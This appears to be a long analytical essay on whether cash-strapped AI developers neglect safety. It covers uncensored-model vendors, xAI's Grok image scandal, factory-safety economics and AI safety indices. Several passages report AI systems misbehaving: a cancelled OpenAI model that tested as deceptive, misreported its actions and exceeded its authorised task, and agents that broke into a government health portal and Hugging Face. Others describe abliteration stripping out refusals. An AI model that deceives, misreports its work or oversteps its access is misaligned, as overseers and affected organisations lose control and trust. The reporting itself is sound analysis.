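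According to a report on Google's developer forum, the filters also let through explicit images they were supposed to stop. If so, they were both too strict and too lax, and a better filter could have reduced both errors. A company can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests without giving up any protection, but doing so takes careful work, and removing the filter is cheaper.

Political frankness means answering contentious questions without hedging or moralising. Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in 2023 with what it called a "rebellious streak" (Fortune, 2023), and Musk later contrasted it with the "woke AI" he accused OpenAI of building. However, Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Grok had blocked claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and that xAI's chief engineer had blamed a former OpenAI employee for the block.

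In July 2025, Grok repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, days after Musk announced an improved version, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). This was harmful, but a model can express extreme political opinions and still refuse to help make a pathogen.

Sexual content ranges from erotic fiction for adults, which is legal in many countries and may harm nobody, to fake nude pictures of real people and images of child abuse. These pictures harm identifiable people who never agreed to appear in them.

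Abliteration openly sells help with tasks that can be dangerous. It advertised its version of GLM-5.3 as doing "the offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work other models refuse to do". (Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.) A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models would not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, but neither limit would stop someone from using them to attack a hospital's computers.

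### Small companies that advertise low refusal rates

Nous Research has been the most explicit about its aims. In the *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) contrasted their model with commercial ones that may refuse requests on moral grounds, and wrote that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". A year later Nous introduced Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned", meaning the model follows the user's values instead of the company's.

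Nous also built a test, RefusalBench, to measure how willing models are to answer. It consists of 166 prompts in 32 categories that other models commonly refuse. A higher score mostly means the model answered more often, although in three categories models earn points for refusing. Hermes 4 scored 57.1%, xAI's Grok 4 51.3%, and GPT-5 11.3%. VentureBeat reports scores of about 17–18% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

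With so few prompts, luck could easily explain the six-point gap between Hermes 4 and Grok 4, but not the gap between either model and GPT-5. But RefusalBench combines several of the four products in one number. A model can raise its score by answering a novelist's question about poison or by helping a poisoner, so a buyer who wants only fewer needless refusals learns little from the score. Nous still uses it as a selling point. Its *Hermes 4 14B*, the page for the smallest version, lists "reduced refusal rates" among the improvements, and its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* again claims the best result of any popular model.

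Venice provides better evidence of demand. In 2025 it had about 20 employees, no outside investors and 850,000 registered users, about 50,000 of whom used it on a given day. By July 2026 it had 3.5 million registered users and about 45 employees. It said it had become profitable in the first quarter, while few of the model developers discussed so far have made a profit. Venice then raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

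Venice sells privacy as well as a lack of filters, and it keeps no record of what people ask. Some users may have joined for the privacy alone, for example to discuss an illness or a divorce. Venice also doesn't train the models it offers, so it avoids a model developer's largest cost.

Venice can still influence the companies that train models. Its chief executive, Erik Voorhees, told Chris (2025) that Venice tests models for censorship before offering them and leaves some out. A small developer that wants to reach Venice's users therefore has a reason to train its model to refuse less, even if its founders have no strong views about censorship.

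None of these companies is a clear example of a cash-strapped developer. Venice was profitable, and Nous had raised $65 million in 2025 for a staff of dozens. Abliteration modifies other companies' models and showed no public sign of being short of money. Many people in this business also seem to believe in what they are selling. An investor in Nous called overcautious models "annoying as hell", and Voorhees has objected to the "paternalistic censorship" of the leading apps. 404 Media reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz gave a grant to Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of Meta's Llama models, so that he could work without having to earn a return. These cases show that small companies can build a business on low refusal rates, but not that a shortage of money leads them to do so.

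### Grok and the push for attention

The best-documented case is xAI, which was well funded. Musk merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. By May one customer had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for its computing capacity, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison. Because xAI was a rich company that wanted to stand out, its case isn't evidence of how companies behave when they are short of money.

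The fullest account is Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026. It draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network that belonged to the same company. Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free apps in Apple's App Store. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk pressed to make Grok more popular and promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot.

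xAI relaxed its rules on sexual content during the same months. It had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. xAI also released Ani, an animated companion with instructions to be jealous, possessive and "always a little horny". Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found that the app sent notifications to continue sexual scenarios and rewarded regular use with "streaks".

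xAI's AI safety team, which had only two or three people for most of 2025, was responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing filters mostly matched pictures against a database of known illegal images, so they could miss an image that Grok had just made. Three senior people overseeing product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

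That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and anyone with an account could use them on a stranger's photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group had examined a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million images, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The estimate for children must therefore rest on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction, but even the lower figure would be more than 18,000.

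Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, and the app entered the App Store's top ten. Siddiqui and colleagues count this as a success for Musk's push, but the scandal was widely reported, and some people surely downloaded the app out of curiosity. The companions seem to have done less well. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that people used them less than xAI had expected, which frustrated Musk.

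California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok refused to produce anything illegal, and that if someone tricked it with a hostile prompt, the company fixed the bug immediately. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. xAI later restricted the image tools and advertised for more safety staff.

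Oregon and Virginia sued the company behind Grok in November 2026. Oregon alleges that Grok's "Spicy" mode, which turned AI-made images into sexualised video clips, was part of an effort to distinguish Grok from competitors. The company replied that the users responsible had broken its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards.

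xAI loosened its model's restrictions partly to catch up with competitors, but probably also because of Musk's beliefs. One former employee said Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The same article reports complaints that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". Musk might have made the same choices even if xAI had been ahead.

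### Whether the other safeguards survive

A company could sell erotic fiction and blunt political answers while blocking help with cyberattacks and biological weapons as strictly as any other company. It would need separate filters for the dangerous subjects, and staff to maintain them. The technology allows this, but the cheap ways of reducing refusals make it less likely.

Abliteration's method targets the model's ability to refuse. The company says it leaves everything else unchanged, which would include the model's coding skill. A model that no longer refuses to write a violent scene may therefore no longer refuse to write malware, unless the company restores that restriction. Venice's milder written instruction may change how a model talks about politics while leaving most of the original developer's refusal training in place.

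Venice's privacy weakens a different safeguard, the review of users' questions over time. A skilled attacker can split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions, and a provider might notice the pattern only by comparing them over weeks. Venice can't do that if it keeps no record of the questions. Its customers have good reasons to want this privacy and get most of the benefit, but the risk falls on the people an attacker might harm.

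A promise not to refuse requests also changes the mix of users a service attracts. To illustrate with invented proportions, suppose one in 10,000 of a leading laboratory's 500 million users, or 50,000 people, wants help with a serious crime. If a fifth of them switch to a less restricted service, along with 0.5% of everyone else, that service gets 10,000 would-be criminals among about 2.5 million users, or one in 250. That is about 40 times the laboratory's proportion, so the service would need to watch its users that much more closely, probably with far fewer staff.

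Evidence from xAI suggests, but doesn't show, that allowing sexual content weakened a company's protection against weapons. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). A former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him that September, before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). xAI also had only a tiny team responsible for protecting against cyberweapons while it was loosening its rules on sexual images. But Musk may simply have disliked several kinds of safety work at once.

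### The case for refusing less

Refusals also harm people with legitimate requests. A hospital's security staff need to know how an attacker would break in, and a model that won't discuss attacks is of little use to them. The attacker can use a different model or take the time to trick this one. Researchers who build filters for abusive content also need examples of what the filters should catch. Abliteration.ai's *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* lists security testers, trust and safety teams and defence contractors among its intended customers. Many of them probably have legitimate work that the leading models obstruct.

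The argument from autonomy is that adults should decide for themselves what to read, write and think about. Voorhees wrote that Venice has no business regulating people's thoughts, including those they develop with a machine's help. In a 2024 Devcon talk, *The Future of AI*, his colleague Teana Baker-Taylor worried that if a few companies control the best models, they could become the arbiters of what is true. Grok's selectively frank answers about its owner are a fair example of that danger, even though its maker sold it as unfiltered.

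Both arguments are strong for questions about politics, medicine or sex between fictional adults, where the person asking bears most of the consequences, but they are much weaker when someone else bears them. A woman whose photograph a stranger "undresses" did not choose that, and an attacker's freedom of thought does not benefit a patient who dies because the attacker shut down a hospital.

A company that removes a model's refusals and rents out the result makes the model's abilities available to people who could not have obtained them alone, because a large model needs expensive chips and most people don't know how to edit one. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A seller can argue that its service makes little difference because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove the refusals at home, but that is true only for people with the right skills and hardware.

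### What limits the strategy

App stores can act quickly. In January 2026, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and warned that it might remove Grok, then approved a later version. Journalists found that users could still get around some of the new restrictions. A small company that depends on its app would have even less room to argue with Apple.

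Payment firms have similar power over anyone who sells sexual content, since a subscription business can hardly survive without taking cards. In 2025 their pressure led two large online game shops, Steam and Itch.io, to remove or hide many adult games. Venice can partly avoid this pressure because developers can buy its cryptocurrency, VVV, and use it to reserve computing capacity without paying for each request.

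Business customers mostly don't want a chatbot that might embarrass them. SpaceX said in its *S-1/A*, a document for investors, that it had a limited number of customers for its AI products compared with some competitors, although it did not blame Grok's reputation. In an earlier version, it warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could lead to lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers and limits on distribution, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Even Abliteration, which sells an unrestricted model, offers business customers a "policy gateway" for setting their own rules, so some of them evidently want restrictions they can choose.

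But some large buyers didn't seem to mind. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, complains that American agencies kept adopting Grok throughout the scandal. Shortly after it broke, the defence secretary announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Branch works for Public Citizen, which campaigns against large technology companies, but the announcement was public.

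Regulators abroad were stricter. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that by May, SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, some of them unrelated to Grok. SpaceX's largest computing customer had agreed to pay it that much every 12 days, but the same bill would have bankrupted Nous or Venice several times over.

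Most of this pressure concerned sexual images, which have recognisable victims and were posted publicly by Grok under its own name. Help with a cyberattack is much harder to see, because the attacker has no reason to say which model wrote the code. Wright found no federal rule requiring American developers to build in particular safeguards, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempted open models. A company that sells dangerous help through a programming interface, as Abliteration does, also doesn't need Apple's App Store.

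## Whether shortage of money predicts carelessness

A company can drop safeguards without being short of money. Venice was profitable when it sold unfiltered answers, and xAI had a rich owner when it loosened Grok's rules. But a shortage may still make carelessness more likely. The best evidence comes from factories and other ordinary workplaces, because economists can compare their accident records before and after a company's finances changed.

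### Injuries and recalls

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched the injury logs that American employers must keep to the accounts of 2,251 publicly traded companies from 2002 to 2009. It first compared each workplace with itself in other years. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, which is one standard deviation in the sample, injuries in the following year were 5.6% higher. For 1,000 employees, that is an increase from about 41 injuries a year to about 44. Injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher.

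Debt is a poor guide to how much cash a company has, however, and injuries showed no link with cash or cash flow in these comparisons. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which was a windfall for those that had such profits.
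- Credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt due at that time.
- Oil rose from around $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, so oil producers had more to spend at their other businesses.

For each event, the study paired workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not. Injuries fell when money came in and rose when it became scarce. A change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets (again one standard deviation) would change injuries by 8.7% in the tax test, 11.9% in the credit test and 8.4% in the oil test.

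Each test has weaknesses. Only 19 companies gained from the oil price. In the credit test, the two groups already had different injury trends before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax result was no longer statistically significant in one of their two types of regression. But a lack of cash probably makes workplaces somewhat more dangerous, because the three events affected largely different companies and it is hard to think of a single hidden cause that would produce the same pattern in all of them.

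These companies became less safe even though injuries were expensive for them. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, including lost production and higher wages for dangerous work, though they advise treating that figure with caution. A company that needs cash now may turn down a safety measure that would pay for itself in a few years. Shortage of money can therefore cause carelessness even when the company itself bears much of the harm.

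Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. Loan contracts often require a company to keep a measure such as net worth above a fixed level, and lenders gain power over the company if it falls below that level. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) used this threshold in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* to study 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a breach, workplace safety cases rose by 22% and penalties by 83%. The rise in cases appeared only at companies with very high debt or no credit rating, and it was smaller where unions were strong. Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to stop a company from gambling with borrowed money. These lenders may have done that, but their demands for savings seem to have put workers at greater risk.

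Customers may be at risk too. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test for causation, Kini and colleagues used two sudden industry-wide falls in cash flow, and also compared companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began with those that had less. The crisis comparison closely resembles Cohn and Wardlaw's, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

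A recall is an ambiguous sign of carelessness, because a cautious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Recalls are also expensive, so companies short of cash have a reason to put them off. If they do, recall counts understate the difference in defects between those companies and better-funded ones.

### When debt seems to make companies safer

In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Golbe and Filer examined 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 American plants between 1972 and 1987. At companies with low profit margins, more debt was associated with fewer serious safety violations. Their estimates imply that a debt ratio 20 points higher was associated with about 10% fewer serious violations at companies with margins of up to 10%, and about 13% fewer at companies losing money. At more profitable companies the link was weak or absent.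 The result for low-margin companies contrasts with Golbe's earlier work on bankruptcy, which explained why a company close to failure might gamble.

Golbe and Filer suggest several reasons. Managers and owners lose a lot in a bankruptcy, so those close to one may be especially keen to avoid an expensive accident. Lenders may also watch an indebted company more closely. Or the company may buy safety equipment that inspectors can easily check, without making the plant safer overall. An AI developer could similarly publish good scores on a public test suite while dropping the harder evaluations.

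In the same study, a profit margin 5 percentage points higher was also associated with about 17% fewer serious violations. Debt is different from a shortage of cash, since a profitable company can owe a great deal and still pay for repairs. A cash-strapped AI developer usually has little debt but no profit.

The result for debt is also fragile. It appears only when Golbe and Filer adjust for lasting differences between plants. Without that adjustment, more debt went with more violations. The adjustment assumes that these differences are unrelated to the owner's debt, but Golbe and Filer themselves infer that they are related. Cohn and Wardlaw's finding is more convincing because they avoid this assumption by comparing each workplace only with itself, and because they count injuries instead of violations.

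But official penalties can overstate or understate safety problems. Golbe and Filer found that inspectors were more likely to penalise indebted companies, although those companies had fewer serious violations. If inspectors are harder on companies in financial trouble, the 83% rise in penalties that Chatterjee and colleagues found may exaggerate the decline in safety.

Golbe and Filer summarise earlier research on other industries, which had mixed results. Railways in financial difficulty had weaker safety records. One study found more accidents at less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, but another found little connection. A study of nuclear plants found no sign that the owner's financial strength affected safety, perhaps because inspectors watch the plants so closely.

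### How far the comparison holds

Most of these companies were large, established and publicly traded, and they had more debt than a young AI developer usually does. Their hazards were familiar, so a manager who delayed replacing a worn cable knew roughly what could happen. Inspectors visited their plants, and the government counted their injuries. An AI developer can skip a dangerous-capability evaluation without anyone outside the company finding out, and any resulting harm may fall on strangers, who can't ask for higher wages in return for the risk. These differences suggest that a shortage of money could affect safety more in AI than in a factory.

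Workplace safety can be a heavy expense. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Patterson-UTI, a drilling company that estimated it had spent $150 million on training and safety improvements over about a decade, equal to 7% of its total income. By contrast, a basic safety programme for Arcee's Trinity Large would have cost about 1.2% as much as the model itself. A shortage of cash is therefore more likely to rule out the delay that testing causes than the tests themselves.

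The effects in factories were also modest. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, until one becomes careless and its chance rises tenfold. If shortage of money instead raised that developer's chance by a tenth, roughly as it did for injuries, its chance would go from 1% to 1.1%, and the chance that at least one of the ten causes a disaster in a given year would rise only from 9.56% to 9.65%. The effect could well be larger for a developer with four months of cash, which is in far worse trouble than a typical company in these studies, but nothing in the factory evidence supports a tenfold rise.

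### Nine AI companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed regular comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the summer edition, it gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

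| Company | Score | Grade | Finances around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | With OpenAI, took over 60% of US venture money in the first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Raised very large sums, with heavy losses |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Belongs to Google, which has large cash flows from other businesses |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Large cash flows from advertising |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Listed in Hong Kong; lost more than four times its revenue in 2025 |
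| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Part of one of China's largest technology companies |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Grew out of a Chinese hedge fund; publishes no accounts |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 |

The scores only partly match how much money each company had. The top three companies could all spend enormous sums, and the bottom two had far less. But Meta could have afforded any safety programme that Anthropic ran, and it scored half as high. Z.ai (the name that Zhipu uses abroad) was losing money heavily, yet it scored the same as Alibaba Cloud. The four companies that could draw on another very large business averaged 1.21, and the other five averaged 1.32.

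Comparing a company with itself over time is more informative. xAI's grade fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F, although it had joined SpaceX in between. Part of the fall may reflect a new indicator for serious incidents, since the Grok image scandal happened in the same months. Even so, access to more money evidently did not make xAI safer by this measure.

A rich owner doesn't guarantee that a safety team gets a large budget. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. BP was one of the largest companies in the world, but investigators partly blamed the explosion on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

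The index also covers safety work that varies widely in cost, which allows a rough test. Its risk assessment grade covers expensive work such as dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+. We would expect this if money mattered, except that Alibaba Cloud also got an F.

The grade for information sharing, by contrast, depends largely on cheap steps such as publishing the standing instructions that a company gives its model, signing voluntary commitments and answering the institute's survey. If lack of money were the main problem, the poorer companies should nearly catch up here. Z.ai did match xAI, at a D, but DeepSeek and Mistral still came last with a D-. Neither of them answered the survey, and nor did Alibaba Cloud or xAI. The survey has only 35 questions, so a company that doesn't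 answer it is probably not withholding information because of the cost.

These grades mostly measure what a company discloses. The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade. A developer whose models are too weak to need some of the tests would too, because the experts grade every company against the same absolute standard.

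The index also leaves out the companies that matter most for this question. The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment in new ones, so it did not grade Arcee or most other small developers. None of the nine companies it graded showed any public sign of being within a few months of closing. A sample of nine could also miss an effect of around 10% among AI developers, the size of effect that Cohn and Wardlaw detected using data from over 2,000 companies.

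### Two small companies that disclosed more

Stanford's transparency index covers a few smaller developers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13 of them on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM came first with 95. Writer, an American company that sells AI tools to businesses, came second with 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs came third with 66. Both have much smaller budgets than the leading laboratories. OpenAI scored 35, Meta 31 and Mistral 18, according to Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

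Writer and AI21 Labs were also among seven companies that submitted their own reports, while Stanford's researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and three others (Stanford CRFM, 2025). Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared a report and engaged with the researchers, so part of the difference in scores reflects effort. Small companies have little effort to spare, but Writer and AI21 Labs chose to put some into reporting.

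AI21 Labs scored 25 in 2023, second to last among the six companies that Stanford has scored in every edition. By 2025 it ranked first among them, and Meta had fallen from first to last. Meta had not released a technical report for its Llama 4 model (Stanford University, 2025), though it had the money to write one.

A high score doesn't show that a company's models are safe. Only ten of the 100 questions directly concern testing a model's risks and reducing them. Others cover, for example, how much water the training run used or how the company organises its staff. There is also no evidence here that Writer or AI21 Labs was short of cash, and small developers that disclose little may be missing altogether. The two companies do show that a developer with a small budget can be more open than companies many times richer.

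### OpenAI's cancelled release

Following one company as its finances change is a better test than ranking several, because its leaders, customers and country mostly stay the same. OpenAI came close to providing such a test in the autumn of 2026. In September it set out to raise $30 billion. According to Landymore, it told investors that month that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month before. Demand for the shares was weak, and some investors complained that the company's finances were opaque.

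On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for how it described its work to users. OpenAI had also suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools, which presumably slowed work on products it hoped to sell.

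OpenAI ran the tests and acted on a bad result, even though a new flagship model shortly before its developer conference might have helped persuade reluctant investors. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a company drops its standards as soon as money becomes harder to raise.

But OpenAI was not in the position the theory describes as most dangerous. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it already had a new model to sell and could wait. A developer like Arcee, which had put most of its capital into one model, would have had much more to lose from cancelling. OpenAI's fundraising was also only beginning to go badly. As far as anyone has reported, it had not yet cut its target to $20 billion, and the company was not about to close.

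Customers would also notice the model's faults. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files will soon object if the agent exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The earlier analysis predicts that even a company gambling on survival will keep testing for such faults. A model that worked perfectly for customers but could help someone make a pathogen would be a better test of whether shortage of money predicts carelessness.

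OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal in June and into Hugging Face in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined a call for the industry to slow down, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision alongside similar warnings from other industry leaders. Releasing a model that had failed its tests would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI was not uniformly careful, as a watchdog accused it in the same month as the decision of failing to publish promised risk assessments.

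The case most plausibly shows that a company with a great deal to lose can remain careful about some risks while its finances get worse. It offers little evidence about a company that has nothing else to sell and can't afford to wait.

### Other explanations

Leaders' beliefs explain several cases that money cannot. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If they think the danger is slight, they have little reason to pay for tests, however much they raise. Elon Musk apparently saw safety measures as censorship, a view that had nothing to do with how much money xAI had. Differences in belief could also explain why Anthropic and Meta score so differently.

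This explanation can be circular because people usually infer beliefs from behaviour. If we decide a company's leaders don't care about safety because it publishes no tests, we can't then use their attitude to explain the missing tests. Public statements only partly solve this problem. The institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that didn't match how their companies behaved commercially or what they asked of lawmakers. Beliefs and money can also affect each other, since founders who care about safety may turn down some investors and attract others.

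Position in the race could explain the high scores at the top of the ranking. The three companies with the highest scores were also among the leaders in capability, and developers have more reason to test stronger models. DeepSeek, near the bottom, did not have a model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies. But the leaders also had the most money, so the ranking can't show whether money or position explains the scores. The race experiment described earlier gives only weak support to the idea that falling behind makes people careless.

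Competition can also loosen the standards of companies that are ahead. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. These were four of the best-funded AI developers in the world, so shortage of money is a poor explanation. The collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described seems a much better one.

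The most promising explanation for the Stanford results is who the companies sell to. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on selling to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, and the three highest scorers were all in this group. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model has reasons to ask how the developer made it. However, the group had only four companies, and IBM's score of 95 raised its average considerably. The fourth, Amazon, scored 39, slightly below the average for all 13 companies. Mistral also sells to businesses and came near the bottom, so having business customers is evidently not enough to make a company transparent.

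Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, not industry-wide pressures. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why companies' priorities differ. AI21 Labs could have become more open because its leaders changed their minds, because its customers asked, or because it was small and saw openness as a cheap way to stand out.

National rules explain some of the pattern in China. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have very different finances but all score between 0.47 and 0.88. None has published a full safety framework, and the institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation. The experts saw a summary of those regulations so that they would not mistake legal differences for neglect. Companies that deal mainly with a regulator may also disclose less to the public than to the government.

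Regulation explains the other scores much less well. The five American companies range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread more than four times that of the Chinese companies. Europe has some of the strictest AI laws, but its leading developer came last. These scores don't show that regulation fails, because a law that has only recently come into force may not have changed much yet.

The AI evidence suggests that shortage of money contributes to carelessness, but is probably not the main cause among large developers. Leaders' priorities fit more of the cases, although that explanation is the hardest to test. Neither index provides much evidence about small developers that are about to run out of cash. The best guide there is still the factory studies, which suggest that such developers would be modestly less safe.

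The downturn in AI investment at the end of 2026 could provide better evidence. Some developers will run out of money early in 2027 and have to raise more in a weak market, while others happened to raise enough in 2026 to wait. Researchers could compare how the two groups change their safety staff, their published evaluations and the time they give outside testers, much as Cohn and Wardlaw compared companies with more and less debt due during the financial crisis. With only a few dozen developers, the comparison could not detect a 10% difference, but it could show whether most of those short of money stop using outside testers while most of the others keep using them.

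## Whether a poorly funded developer can reach the frontier

A careless small developer can contribute to a catastrophe only if its models are capable enough to help cause one. Most developers with little money are well behind the frontier, but their carelessness can still matter, because a company that never matches the best model of the day may, in a few years, build one that can do what today's best model does. If a 2026 model can break into a hospital's network, a 2028 model with the same ability will threaten any hospital that hasn't improved its defences.

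### What the frontier costs

The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* found that by July 2026 the record cost had risen roughly tenfold since OpenAI trained GPT-4, which was released in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less over a year, $141 million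 and $216 million, and their final runs took up 23% and 12% of those totals.

Spending has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, Anthropic spends $20 million, the total cost of Arcee AI's Trinity models, in less than five hours.

Researchers also compare training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Epoch AI reports that this number has grown about fivefold a year at the frontier since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time and trained on 17 trillion tokens,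 so its run took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table compares it with other models. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The other computation figures are also Epoch AI estimates.

| Model | Released | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
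| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | January 2026 | 1.3 | – |

Epoch AI calls its estimates of the computation used to train Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. If they are roughly right, OpenAI got a slightly better model than xAI with about an eighth of the computation, so skill can make up for a good deal of money. To match GPT-5, Arcee would have had to make up for a much larger gap, because its training run was about a fiftieth the size of GPT-5's.

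### How far behind the best open-weight models are

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. Chinese models, most of them open-weight in recent years, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months (Epoch AI).

Open models lag further behind the frontier on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

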